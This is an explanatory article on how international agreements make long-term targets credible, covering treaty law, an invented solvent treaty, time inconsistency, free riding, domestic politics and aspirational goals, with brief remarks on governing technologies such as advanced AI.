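# Long-term targets in international agreements, what keeps them credible, and their use in governing transformative technologies

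## What long-term targets are and how treaties hold them

A long-term target in an international agreement is an outcome that governments agree to reach a generation or more from now, or a rule they intend to keep for at least that long. Examples include ending the use of ozone-destroying chemicals, limiting global warming and eliminating nuclear weapons. The ministers who agree on a target will usually have left office long before it falls due, and they cannot directly bind their successors. Agreements therefore include provisions meant to make the target credible, so that others have good reason to expect later governments to keep the promise. A common one is an interim target, a step with an earlier deadline that lets voters and treaty partners judge a government while it is still in power.

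Governments signed conventions on climate change and biodiversity at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. More than thirty years later, neither problem appears resolved, according to *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026). The paper counts the protection of the ozone layer as a partial exception.

### Long-term policy problems

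Sprinz and Tørstad use a definition that goes back to Sprinz (2009), in *Long-Term Environmental Policy*. A public problem is long-term if it lasts at least one generation, involves deep uncertainty that grows with the length of time, and has features of a public good both in how it arises and in how people respond to it.

Sprinz counts a problem as long-term if the harm lasts, or the remedy takes, at least a generation, set at 25 years. Many environmental problems fall outside this definition. A treatment plant can make water drinkable within minutes, and wolves can return to a region that lost them. Replacing an energy system built on fossil fuels, by contrast, takes longer than any single parliament's term.

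Deep uncertainty exists when the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or what figures to put into a model of it. Sprinz gives the example of the price of carbon offsets under a 50 per cent cut in emissions over half a century, which nobody has experience of predicting. A figure set in a treaty today may therefore turn out too lax or impossibly strict.

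A stable climate is a public good, which means it benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. A country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with countries that do nothing, which tempts others to free-ride. Emitters also pass part of their costs on to everyone else, including people not yet born. The World Resources Institute's *Is Long-Term Climate Policy Feasible?* describes these features of climate change.

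### The legal vocabulary

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, by which states or international organisations create rights and duties for themselves. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the same rules apply whether the text is called a convention, protocol, charter or covenant, as long as the governments intended to bind themselves. Governments adopted the 1992 Rio Declaration to state aspirations, not to bind themselves.

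A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party to it. States usually consent in two steps. A state first signs the treaty, which shows that it is willing to proceed and obliges it in the meantime to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then gives its consent by ratifying the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Most treaties with many members enter into force once a fixed number of states have ratified them.

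Amending a treaty generally means going through similar formalities again, which can take years. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, adopted an amendment with emission limits for 2013 to 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period (International Court of Justice advisory opinion on climate change, circulated by the United Nations in 2025). A few treaties allow a faster route, called adjustment, in which a vote changes an existing obligation for all parties without fresh ratification.

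Governments negotiate many environmental treaties in stages, first agreeing on a framework convention and then adding protocols, which are separate treaties. Framework conventions have no fixed legal definition, but Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, finds that they typically contain the objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leave the detailed rules to protocols. This allows states to start meeting before they can agree on numerical targets.

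The conference of the parties, or COP, is the meeting that governs the treaty, and every party has a seat in it. Its decisions do not automatically have the force of the treaty. The Court held that they can create binding obligations where the treaty provides for it, and can otherwise count as evidence of how the parties understand the text.

When a COP decides by consensus, a proposal passes if no party objects, so a single government can block it. Other bodies vote when consensus fails. According to a paper of the UNCCD, the UN desertification convention, the rules of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste allow a two-thirds majority of parties "present and voting" as a last resort. In the draft rules for the high seas treaty (United Nations, 2025), that phrase covers only parties that cast a yes or a no, so absences and abstentions can reduce the number of votes needed. If 50 of 60 parties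 attend and 14 abstain, 24 of the remaining 36 can carry the decision.

The climate COP has no such fallback. Its parties apply draft rules of procedure, except rule 42 on voting, according to a guide for presiding officers from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2017). Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* reports that consensus applies by default because the convention required the parties to adopt their rules by consensus, and they never did. Grist, an environmental news outlet, traces the deadlock to 1991, when Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected to a two-thirds vote as a last resort.

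### Goals, obligations and mechanisms

A goal is an outcome that the parties to a treaty want. An obligation is what each party must do, or a specific result it must achieve. A mechanism is an arrangement that makes others believe a party will meet its obligation. Discussions of treaties often fail to distinguish the three.

The UN climate convention sets a goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. As Sprinz and Tørstad point out, the text gives neither the means nor a date. The goal still has legal effect, because the Court uses it to interpret the convention's other provisions. But a different article sets out what a particular government must do, using the word "shall" to mark binding duties.

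Some of those duties are obligations of result. For example, each party must publish an inventory of its emissions, and a party that publishes none is in breach however hard it tried. Others are obligations of conduct, such as the duty to co-operate in developing cleaner technology. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not merely because the hoped-for outcome doesn't occur. The Court warned against treating this distinction as strict. A state that adopts a climate policy as a mere formality has not met its duty to adopt policies.

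*The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, distinguishes how firmly a rule binds (obligation) from how exactly it states what to do (precision) and how far outsiders such as courts interpret and apply it (delegation). A duty to co-operate, for example, can be fully binding but leave states to decide almost everything about how they co-operate.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* (2003) that formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all make compliance more likely by increasing what a state loses if it breaches an agreement. Legal form therefore helps make an obligation credible as well as creating it.

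### An invented treaty for 2055

Suppose that sixty states conclude a treaty about an industrial solvent in 2027. One of them, Arland, makes 10,000 tonnes of the solvent a year.

In the first draft, the parties only "aim to end world production by 2055". Because this is just a shared goal, if factories are still running in 2056, the parties have failed collectively and nobody can identify a particular state that broke its commitment.

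The second draft obliges each party to end production on its own territory by the end of 2055, so Arland must now achieve a specific result. But no government can miss the deadline before 2056, after seven four-year terms of office, and a government that licensed a new solvent plant in 2030 would not violate the treaty.

Interim targets create obligations before the final deadline. For example, a treaty might limit Arland's production to 10,000 tonnes in 2032, 5,000 in 2040 and 1,500 in 2048. The government in office in 2040 could then breach the treaty itself, and investors would have reason to hesitate before funding a plant designed to run for thirty years.

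So far only Arland knows how much it produces. The reporting requirement means it must send the other parties yearly figures for production, imports and exports. Arland compiles these figures itself, but the other parties can partly check them against their own. If Arland reports selling 800 tonnes to a neighbour that reports buying 1,400, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

Review adds fixed dates, say every five years, on which the parties go through the reports together. Each party then has to answer to the others, even if its obligations stay the same. If Arland is still making 9,000 tonnes in 2037, its delegates have to explain to 59 other governments how they will get to 5,000 in three years.

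Parties can also use a review to loosen the rules. A ratchet prevents this by requiring each new commitment to be at least as strong as the last. Suppose Arland must now file its own limit at every review, within the ceilings that the treaty already sets. Once it has promised 4,000 tonnes, it may later promise 3,500 but not 4,500. If a cheap substitute appears, it can lower its limits faster than the original schedule requires. However, a party that expects the ratchet has a reason to start with a weak offer, so that it can easily improve on it later.

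All of this still depends on Arland's honesty. Monitoring means collecting information about what parties do, and verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping a specific obligation. Inspectors visit plants, and sampling stations measure how much solvent is in the air. A hidden factory might have run for a decade under self-reporting, but these checks could expose it much sooner. The time between the start of a breach and its discovery is the detection lag, and shortening it reduces what a party can gain by cheating.

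Being caught may do little more than embarrass Arland. A sanction adds a further penalty, such as a ban on trade in the solvent and in goods made with it. Guzman offers an explanation for why states sometimes leave sanctions out of treaties. When a firm breaks a contract, it pays damages to the other side. When a state breaks a treaty, the reputation or trade it loses benefits hardly anyone, so sanctions leave the parties worse off as a group whenever a breach happens anyway.

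A harsher sanction benefits the parties overall only if it deters enough breaches to outweigh the extra harm it does when a breach still occurs. Suppose a breach by Arland does 40 units of net harm (the damage to others minus Arland's gain) and Arland loses another 10 in reputation. If the chance of breach is 30 per cent, the expected joint loss is 0.3 × 50, or 15. With a trade ban, sanctions would cause a loss of 40 instead of 10. If the ban lowers the chance of breach to 20 per cent, the expected joint loss is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is slightly worse than without the ban. If it lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the expected joint loss falls to 8, and the ban is well worth having.

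The last addition is a withdrawal clause. General treaty law presumes that a party may not leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, so governments that want a way out include one. If Arland can leave on one year's notice, it can announce its departure in 2038 and lawfully ignore the limit for 2040. The inspections and the penalties for breach would also stop applying to Arland. But the same clause may be why a cautious parliament ratified the treaty. A notice period of five years would hold Arland to the limits for longer and give the other parties time to respond.

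### The main treaties

Real agreements combine these parts in different ways. The ones that matter most for long-term targets are:

- The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), a framework convention, and its Montreal Protocol (1987), which sets dates for phasing out ozone-depleting substances.
- The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), the parent treaty of the climate regime.
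- The Kyoto Protocol (1997), with binding emission limits for developed countries and economies in transition.
- The Paris Agreement (2015), under which each party writes its own climate pledge, the nationally determined contribution or NDC, and renews it every five years.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), on conserving species and ecosystems.
- The UN Convention to Combat Desertification (1994), on land degradation in dry regions.
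- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), which bars most parties from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits all of them to pursue disarmament negotiations.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), which ban whole classes of weapons with no end date.

### Technologies with long-run effects

A transformative technology changes how economies, armies or ecosystems work, and its effects last for generations, so it poses long-term policy problems of its own. Nuclear fission was one such technology, and governments now face similar problems with climate engineering, biotechnology and advanced AI. These technologies differ from Arland's solvent in ways that make a treaty harder to sustain.

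One difference is the speed of change. A solvent will be the same molecule in 2055 as in 2027, so a limit in tonnes keeps its meaning. A limit on a fast-moving technology may describe equipment that nobody uses any more by the time enough states have ratified it. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the United States exploded a bomb in 1945, which is less time than the eight years the Kyoto amendment took to enter into force.

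Another is dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve harmless and harmful ends. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, and laboratory methods for making vaccines can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Arland can give up its solvent once a substitute exists, but a ban on a dual-use technology would take away the benefits along with the danger. The rules therefore have to separate permitted from forbidden uses, and inspectors have to judge what a facility is for as well as whether it exists.

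The third is irreversibility. Sprinz distinguishes preventing an unwanted outcome from recovering after it has happened. An overfished stock may return over decades if fleets fish less, but when a species with no substitute goes extinct, its role in the ecosystem is lost too. If Arland exceeds its limit by 1,000 tonnes one year, it can cut an extra 1,000 tonnes the next. A party can't compensate in this way for releasing an organism that spreads by itself, or for publishing an AI model that thousands of people have already copied. If such a breach were discovered only at a five-yearly review, sanctions could punish the party responsible but it would be too late to undo the damage.

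## Why governments abandon long-term promises

A government may drop a long-term promise because enforcing it looks like a mistake once the date arrives, because it can benefit from other states' efforts without making its own, or because the people at home who lose from the policy have become more powerful than its supporters. Economists and political scientists have developed these explanations largely separately, and they lead to different advice on how to design a treaty.

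### Time inconsistency

Time inconsistency occurs when the best plan made today for a future date is no longer the best choice for whoever decides on that date. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people believed a government's promise never to build flood defences, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will protect the flood plain once it is settled, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

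Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that investors in the 1970s were holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls later.

In the paper's two-period model, people make a decision x₁ in the first period that depends partly on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A planner who chooses both policies at the outset accounts for the effect of π₂ on x₁. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ ignores that effect, because x₁ has already been made. The planner and the government choose the same π₂ only if future policy does not affect x₁, or if that effect makes no difference to welfare.

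The government in the model weighs the whole future correctly, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to end up with a poor result. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even without a conflict of interests, in a society of identical households.

Suppose that Arland, the solvent-making state in the invented treaty, announces that it will enforce an emission limit on its chemical industry in ten years' time. The industry first decides whether to invest in clean plant. The government then decides whether to enforce the limit or grant a waiver. The outcomes are worth the following to each side:

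| Industry's choice | Government's choice | Value to industry | Value to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Enforce | 40 | +30 |
| Do not invest | Enforce | 0 | −30 |
| Do not invest | Waive | 70 | 0 |

Assume also that the government gains nothing by waiving the limit for an industry that has already invested.

We can predict the outcome by starting with the last decision, which is the government's. If the industry has not invested, the government loses 30 by enforcing, because factories close and jobs are lost, and loses nothing by granting a waiver, so it grants the waiver. The industry foresees this. It would get 70 from not investing and 40 from investing, so it does not invest, and the government ends up with 0.

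Now suppose the government can bind itself to enforce the limit whatever happens. The industry gets 40 if it invests and 0 if it doesn't, so it invests, and the government gets 30. The government does better because it gave up the option of not enforcing the limit, and it never has to close a factory.

The commitment doesn't have to be certain. If the industry puts the chance of enforcement at p, keeping the old plant is worth 70(1 − p) on average, which falls below 40 once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A treaty can supply the commitment if granting the waiver would breach it and Arland would lose more than 30 in trade or reputation as a result, because Arland would then lose less by enforcing. But the industry earns 40 under a firm commitment and 70 without one, so it has good reason to lobby against such a treaty.

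*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a related effect between governments, the hold-up problem. A country that has built a lot of renewable energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners press it to accept a lower limit at the next negotiation. Governments that expect this invest too little before the talks. In Harstad's models, the loss can be so large that a series of short agreements leaves every country worse off than no agreement.

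### Free riding between states

A government that could bind its own industry might still prefer to breach a treaty while others comply. The standard way to study this is a repeated game. Suppose two states have agreed on a limit, and each chooses in every period whether to comply. A state receives T if it breaches alone, R if both comply and P if both breach, where T is greater than R and R is greater than P. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, with 0 for a state that complies alone. In a single round, each state does better by breaching, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaches. Both therefore breach and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by complying.

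Repetition helps because a state that cheats today may lose the other's co-operation tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 received one period later. Suppose each state complies until it discovers a breach and then breaches for ever, and that discovery takes k periods (the detection lag). Permanent compliance is worth

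R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A cheating state receives T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P. Rearranging gives the condition

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

When breaches are detected slowly, only very patient governments will comply. With the textbook figures, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 if the other state discovers a breach after one period. The minimum rises to the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79, with a lag of three periods, and to about 0.93 with a lag of ten.

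Elections make governments less patient. Suppose a government cares only about what happens while it is in office, values next year at 95 per cent of this year, and has a 15 per cent chance of losing power in any year. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If each period is a year, that is high enough to sustain compliance with a lag of three years, but not four.

The chance of detection matters as well as the delay. If a one-period breach has a 50% chance of ever being detected, the same payoffs require a δ of at least two-thirds. Harstad concludes more generally that better monitoring allows states to agree on deeper cuts. The argument also assumes that there is no known last round. If both states know which round is the last, each will breach in it, since no punishment can follow. Expecting this, they will also breach in the round before, and so on back to the first.

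The condition also rests on the assumption that a breach brings a temporary gain and that the other side can punish it afterwards. That assumption may not hold for advanced AI if one breach could secure a lasting advantage.

### Small or shallow agreements

No outside authority can force a state to join a treaty or obey it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying are in each member's own interest, given how the others will respond. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied such agreements using a model of the decision to sign and a repeated game. In both, treaties achieved little more than no co-operation when many countries shared the resource.

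Harstad's simplest model of membership shows why. In a version with round numbers, each unit of emissions that a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and cutting x units costs that country x²/2, net of its own benefit. The members choose the cuts that are best for the group, so each cuts as many units as it has fellow members.

In a coalition of four, each member cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5 and receives a benefit of 9 from the others' cuts, for a net gain of 4.5. If one member leaves, the other three reduce their cuts to 2 units each, and it receives 6 at no cost, so it does better by leaving. In a coalition of three, a member gains 2 whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest stable size. The incentive to leave grows with membership, and in a coalition of ten, a member gains 40.5 by staying and 72 by leaving.

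The stable coalition size of three depends on the particular cost and benefit curves and on the assumption that nobody else leaves after the first departure. If members foresee that one exit will set off others, coalitions of five, eight, thirteen or twenty can also hold together in this model.

Actual treaties are often much larger still, and nearly every country is a party to the Paris Agreement. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when every state joins a treaty negotiated by consensus, states free ride by promising too little. Deeper promises would need heavier punishments to sustain them, but these usually hurt the states that impose them too, so the threat of punishment is not very credible. On this account, a treaty can have wide membership and a good compliance record despite serious free riding. Barrett still sees a case for a broad but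 shallow treaty on climate change, because the total cost of a given cut falls as more countries share it.

Barrett also questions the threat to end co-operation for ever, on which the repeated game relies. After a breach, states can renegotiate, and they usually have good reason to because all of them would gain from co-operating again. With three or more parties, the possibility of renegotiation may rule out full co-operation. Full co-operation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because stronger temptations to defect require harsher penalties, which are less credible.

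Barrett and Harstad differ on whether it is harder to get states to join a treaty or to comply with it. Barrett reasons that the worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, so a punishment strong enough to keep states in the treaty will also keep them compliant. Harstad points out that when a state openly stays out, the others reduce their efforts straight away, whereas a state that joins and cheats benefits from their full efforts until they notice. Which view is right depends largely on how quickly others detect cheating. If they discover it almost at once, a state gains little more by cheating than by staying out, but a long delay can make cheating much more attractive.

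### Winners and losers at home

In models of free riding, each state is a single decision-maker with settled interests. Sprinz and Tørstad found in their review of the field that researchers have increasingly turned to conflicts within countries, especially since the Paris Agreement left governments to write their own pledges. Aklin and Mildenberger argued for this approach in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), on the grounds that conflict over who gains and who loses characterises climate politics, rather than collective action.

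*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020) presents climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up warming, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. A policy strict enough to protect the second group can make the first group's assets worthless. On this view, a government abandons its promise when the first group wins, whatever other countries are doing.

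The opposition can extend well beyond coal and oil companies. Sprinz and Tørstad cite research by Cory and colleagues, which found that firms outside the highest-emitting industries did most of the lobbying against climate policy in the United States. Many of these firms supplied the polluters or bought from them.

Urpelainen (2012), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility, and Uncertainty*, modelled a "green" government, which is very concerned about warming, that may be replaced by a "brown" one that is only mildly concerned. Urpelainen found that the prospect of a successor neglecting its policy gives the green government a stronger case for acting early and a stronger incentive to negotiate a global treaty while it is still in power.

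Suppose, as an invented example, that cutting x units of emissions in one term of office costs x²/2, and that the remaining harm is (12 − total cuts)²/2. A green government that expects a like-minded successor does best to cut 4 units and leave another 4 to the next term. If it expects a brown successor that will cut only 2, it does best to cut 5 itself, but total cuts still fall from 8 units to 7.

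The same reasoning applies to governments of other parties. In *Strategic choice of stock pollution*, Voß studied a conservative government that expects a green successor and must also make its choices with that successor in mind. A government may therefore sign a treaty to restrain its domestic opponents more than itself, which gives them a reason to withdraw once they take office.

This explanation differs from time inconsistency because it involves changing preferences. Arland's government grants a waiver even though it wants the same things as it did ten years before, whereas Urpelainen's brown government breaks with the earlier plan because it never agreed with it.

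### Testing the explanations

Aklin and Mildenberger's 2020 article set out to test the free-riding account. According to Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, the article derived two predictions from that account, that governments would match one another's policies and that they would do nothing unless a formal agreement limited free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger found that the record of climate policy supported neither prediction. Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that standard models of free riding do not make these predictions, so the tests provide little evidence for or against that account.

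The models described above support Kennard and Schnakenberg's point. In Harstad's example, a country outside any coalition still cuts its emissions to the extent that it benefits from doing so, regardless of what others do. The model therefore predicts some action without a treaty, but not that countries will match each other's cuts. In Barrett's work, if each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a country will cut less when others cut more. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that free riding still lacks support in the data.

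Action without a treaty doesn't refute the theory of free riding, which concerns how far each country falls short of what would be best for all. But the theory is hard to confirm, because it can hold whether or not countries match each other's efforts. Harstad concedes that global climate agreements provide only two data points, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and relies on models for that reason.

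Evidence for domestic conflict is more direct, though narrower. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a study by Bolet and colleagues in which Spanish coal workers gave electoral support to a phase-out that came with a compensation agreement. Colantone and colleagues found that people affected by Milan's ban on polluting cars, who received no compensation, shifted towards the populist party Lega. These findings show that losses and compensation can move votes, but not how often lost votes cause a government to abandon a target decades away, or how much more it would have promised if its treaty partners had been reliable.

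In *Time Inconsistency and Credibility in Long-Term Climate Policy*, Sprinz and Tørstad compared the rates of reduction implied by countries' climate targets for 2030 and 2050. Most countries had backloaded their cuts, leaving much steeper reductions for 2030–2050 than for 2015–2030. Urpelainen's model implies that a green government worried about its successor would make steeper cuts early, so either few governments are green in that sense or something else outweighs the incentive. Time inconsistency explains backloading more easily, since a distant promise is easy to make and the government that has to carry it out will make its own decision. But a government that wants to free ride, or to avoid a fight with its coal industry, would also delay cuts. Backloading correlated strongly with corruption, which suggests that domestic institutions matter, although a correlation cannot establish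 the cause.

Single cases are also hard to interpret, because several explanations can be true of the same one. Canada found its Kyoto commitment costly and withdrew in 2011. Harstad treats this as a failure of self-enforcement, since the other parties could not make Canada stay. Someone who favoured time inconsistency as the explanation would look at whether Canadian firms had ever invested as if the limit would apply to them, and someone who favoured domestic conflict would look at who stood to lose from compliance and how much influence they had over the government.

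### Remedies and how they interact

The usual advice for dealing with time inconsistency is to take the later decision away from the government of the day. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. A rule can still allow for uncertainty. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a rule may prescribe the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, or specify in advance different responses to different circumstances.

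A stronger version is delegation, in which politicians set the goal and an independent body pursues it. Many countries give their central banks this role. Sprinz and Tørstad report that governments have delegated far less on climate and biodiversity, and that even the European Union has never created an autonomous climate or environmental regulator. An independent regulator in Arland could refuse the waiver because it would not have to face voters over the lost jobs. A parliament could still abolish the regulator, so delegation, like other national measures to bind successors, makes enforcement more likely but not certain.

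States rely on reciprocity to discourage free riding, so each complies only if the others do. In the repeated game, they can strengthen reciprocity by detecting breaches sooner or by making them less profitable. Harstad finds that clean technology makes breaches less profitable, since a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from burning extra fuel. In some of the models, the best self-enforcing treaty therefore requires more investment in clean energy than the emission limits alone would justify.

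Trade restrictions can punish both countries that stay out of an agreement and members that break it. But Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that restrictions strong enough to be effective for climate may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

Rules that delay policy changes can conflict with quick reciprocity. A two-year delay would stop a government from granting a sudden waiver, but if it also applied to the government's response when a treaty partner cheats, the partner would gain from cheating for two more years. With annual periods and detection after one year, the effective lag would rise from one period to three, and the minimum discount factor (δ) needed to sustain cooperation would rise from 0.5 to 0.79. A treaty that uses both devices needs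 penalties set in advance that can take effect without new legislation.

When domestic opposition is the obstacle, researchers recommend compensating the workers, firms and regions that would otherwise fight the policy. The Spanish agreement is an example. But compensation can create its own time-inconsistency problem. Sprinz and Tørstad cite work by Sen and von Schickfus on Germany's proposals to phase out coal, in which investors expected the government to pay for assets that the policy would make worthless. Such expectations raise the cost of the policy and can encourage people to build more of those assets, much as the prospect of levees encourages building on a flood plain.

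Arland's figures show how commitment can reduce the compensation a government has to pay. If the industry is sure of a waiver, the government has to pay it 30 to make investing as attractive as not investing, which uses up everything the government gains. If the industry thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of enforcement, not investing is worth only 56 to it on average. A payment of just over 16 then gets the clean plant built, and the government keeps nearly 14.

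## Aspirational goals and legally binding targets

Many treaties contain goals that no particular state is obliged to reach, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Diplomats work hard to negotiate these goals, but researchers disagree about whether the goals change what governments do.

### Goals without obligations

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter* (2025), Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer compiled a list, which they believe is complete, of 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues. They counted an objective as an aspirational goal if it was specific, went well beyond existing policy and created no legal obligation.

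Of the 696 agreements, 371 set a challenging objective. The researchers removed 145 of these because the objective was too vague and 22 because it was too modest. They removed another 111 that combined the goal with binding targets for the same purpose, because those targets alone could explain any later change in policy. The remaining 93 agreements fell into 18 regimes, or groups of agreements on one issue. Ten dealt with small or local problems, which left eight for closer study.

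For each regime, the researchers asked whether governments had set up a way to measure progress and whether they had adopted costly policies they probably would not have adopted otherwise.

| Regime | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marine fisheries | Conserve fish stocks for the long term | Little enforcement, and serious depletion of stocks |
| Plant protection | Stop plant pests from spreading | Over 100 of 186 parties had not begun their required reporting by 2010 |
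| Haze in Southeast Asia | Prevent smoke from land and forest fires | Indonesia, the dominant country in the region, did not ratify until 2014 |
| Desertification | Combat desertification and reduce the effects of drought | Desertification increased |
| Climate before Paris | Prevent dangerous interference with the climate; later, stay below 2°C | Talks on dividing up emissions failed in 2009 |
| Oil discharge from ships | Eliminate intentional pollution | Costly changes, but for other reasons |
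| Acid rain in Europe | Gradually reduce and prevent air pollution | Costly changes, with a marginal effect of the goal possible in Britain |
| Ozone depletion | Protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer | Costly changes, with an effect of the goal possible |

A change in policy after governments adopt a goal does not show that the goal caused it. Benveniste and colleagues therefore traced how governments made their decisions on oil, acid rain and ozone, looking for signs of six possible mechanisms:

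- Governments learn from the goal what other governments want, and coordinate their policies around it.
- The goal passes on expert knowledge in a form simple enough for ministers to use.
- Leaders come to see the goal as legitimate and follow it to protect their standing.
- Companies, cities and other bodies adopt the goal voluntarily, without waiting for their governments (orchestration).
- Campaigners and voters use the goal to put pressure on a reluctant government (mobilisation).
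- The goal strengthens support in countries that are already leading, whose technology and market rules later draw in other countries (catalysis).

They found no sign of any of these in the oil case. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks on tankers, and owners complied almost fully despite the expense. But the negotiators had hardly mentioned the goal, and President Carter had threatened to impose such equipment on every tanker entering an American port.

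By the time the 1979 convention on acid rain took effect in 1983, most Western European governments had committed to large emissions cuts. Britain, the main exception, resisted until the late 1980s, when environmental campaigns and the rise of the Green Party meant that resisting would lose the government votes. The goal may have helped the campaigners a little, but the end of the miners' strike and the arrival of North Sea gas had also made it easier to burn less coal.

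The ozone case gives the best evidence that aspirational goals have an effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and solvents, but its preamble named elimination as the "ultimate objective". Britain led the opposition to a phase-out target that December. In March 1989 it hosted a conference where governments repeated the preamble's phrase and agreed that it should mean a ban. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC use by 1996. But a scientific panel had meanwhile reported ozone losses much larger than models had predicted, and those findings could have led to the same agreement without the goal.

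Benveniste and colleagues conclude that aspirational goals can at most encourage states that are already willing, or nearly so. Arland's emission limit, described earlier, suggests why. The industry there invests in clean plant only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 43 per cent. A goal that raises its estimate by five percentage points would lead it to invest if the estimate started at 40 per cent, but not if it started at 10.

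### Limits of the study

With eight regimes and two possible successes, the study cannot estimate how often aspirational goals work. Its definition is also a problem. The study gives 1.5°C as an example of a specific goal, but of the goals it examined only the 2°C limit contains a number, so it mostly tests vaguer ones. The ozone goal that seems to have had an effect was in a treaty that also imposed binding cuts and trade restrictions, so the goal's contribution is hard to isolate.

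Reverse causality can make a goal look more or less effective than it was. Governments tend to adopt a goal when concern about a problem is already rising, and the same concern may later produce new policies that are then credited to the goal. But governments may also choose unenforceable goals for the problems they are least willing to tackle. Benveniste and colleagues suggest that states with a firm consensus generally went straight to binding targets. If so, the failures on fisheries and haze may reflect how difficult those problems were, and a binding target might have failed too.

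The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a distant goal alone can change policy, but less reason to doubt that it helps.

### The case for distant goals

Supporters of distant goals often describe them as focal points, meaning options that stand out enough for people to settle on them without detailed bargaining. Thousands of companies and cities have registered climate commitments since 2015. Many use the Paris temperature goal as their benchmark, which saves each of them from working out its own.

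The political scientist Thomas Hale developed the idea of catalytic cooperation, in which early action by a few countries lowers the cost for the rest. German subsidies for solar power, for example, arguably helped make panels cheaper everywhere. A distant goal could contribute by encouraging the countries that move first, even if it had no direct effect on the others. However, countries willing to move first may not need encouragement.

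Goals may also influence investors, who have to judge policy decades ahead. Sprinz and Tørstad cite research by Dolphin and colleagues indicating that long-term climate policies can signal credibility to investors. The French policy institute IDDRI (2025) describes the Paris goals, set under a treaty with no expiry date, as a way to make governments and companies anticipate change.

A government that misses an aspirational goal may also face social consequences. Higham (2026), in *The Aspirational Politics of Global Net Zero*, disputes the common expectation that nobody will mind a missed goal as long as there has been some progress. Governments and companies can use a shared goal as a standard by which to blame one another, and the blame can be damaging.

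Climate policy since Paris is consistent with this more hopeful view. Benveniste and colleagues report that policies in place by 2023 would reduce emissions in 2030 by about 10 billion tonnes, from the 66 billion expected under 2010 policies. Small island states had fought for the 1.5°C goal, and a 2018 scientific report on it preceded a wave of pledges to reach net zero by mid-century. The researchers think it is too soon to say whether the goal caused any of this. They also point out that 1.5°C, unlike the older goals, can become physically impossible, which might discourage governments from trying.

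### Vague wording

A state reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Net-zero promises differ in which gases they cover and whether they allow credits for removals abroad. Suppose Arland emits 100 million tonnes a year, 75 million of them carbon dioxide, and promises "net zero by 2050". If the promise covers only carbon dioxide, and Arland may buy credits for 30 million tonnes of removals abroad, it can keep its promise while emitting 55 million tonnes a year. A promise that covered all gases and ruled out credits would limit Arland's emissions to what it removes at home.

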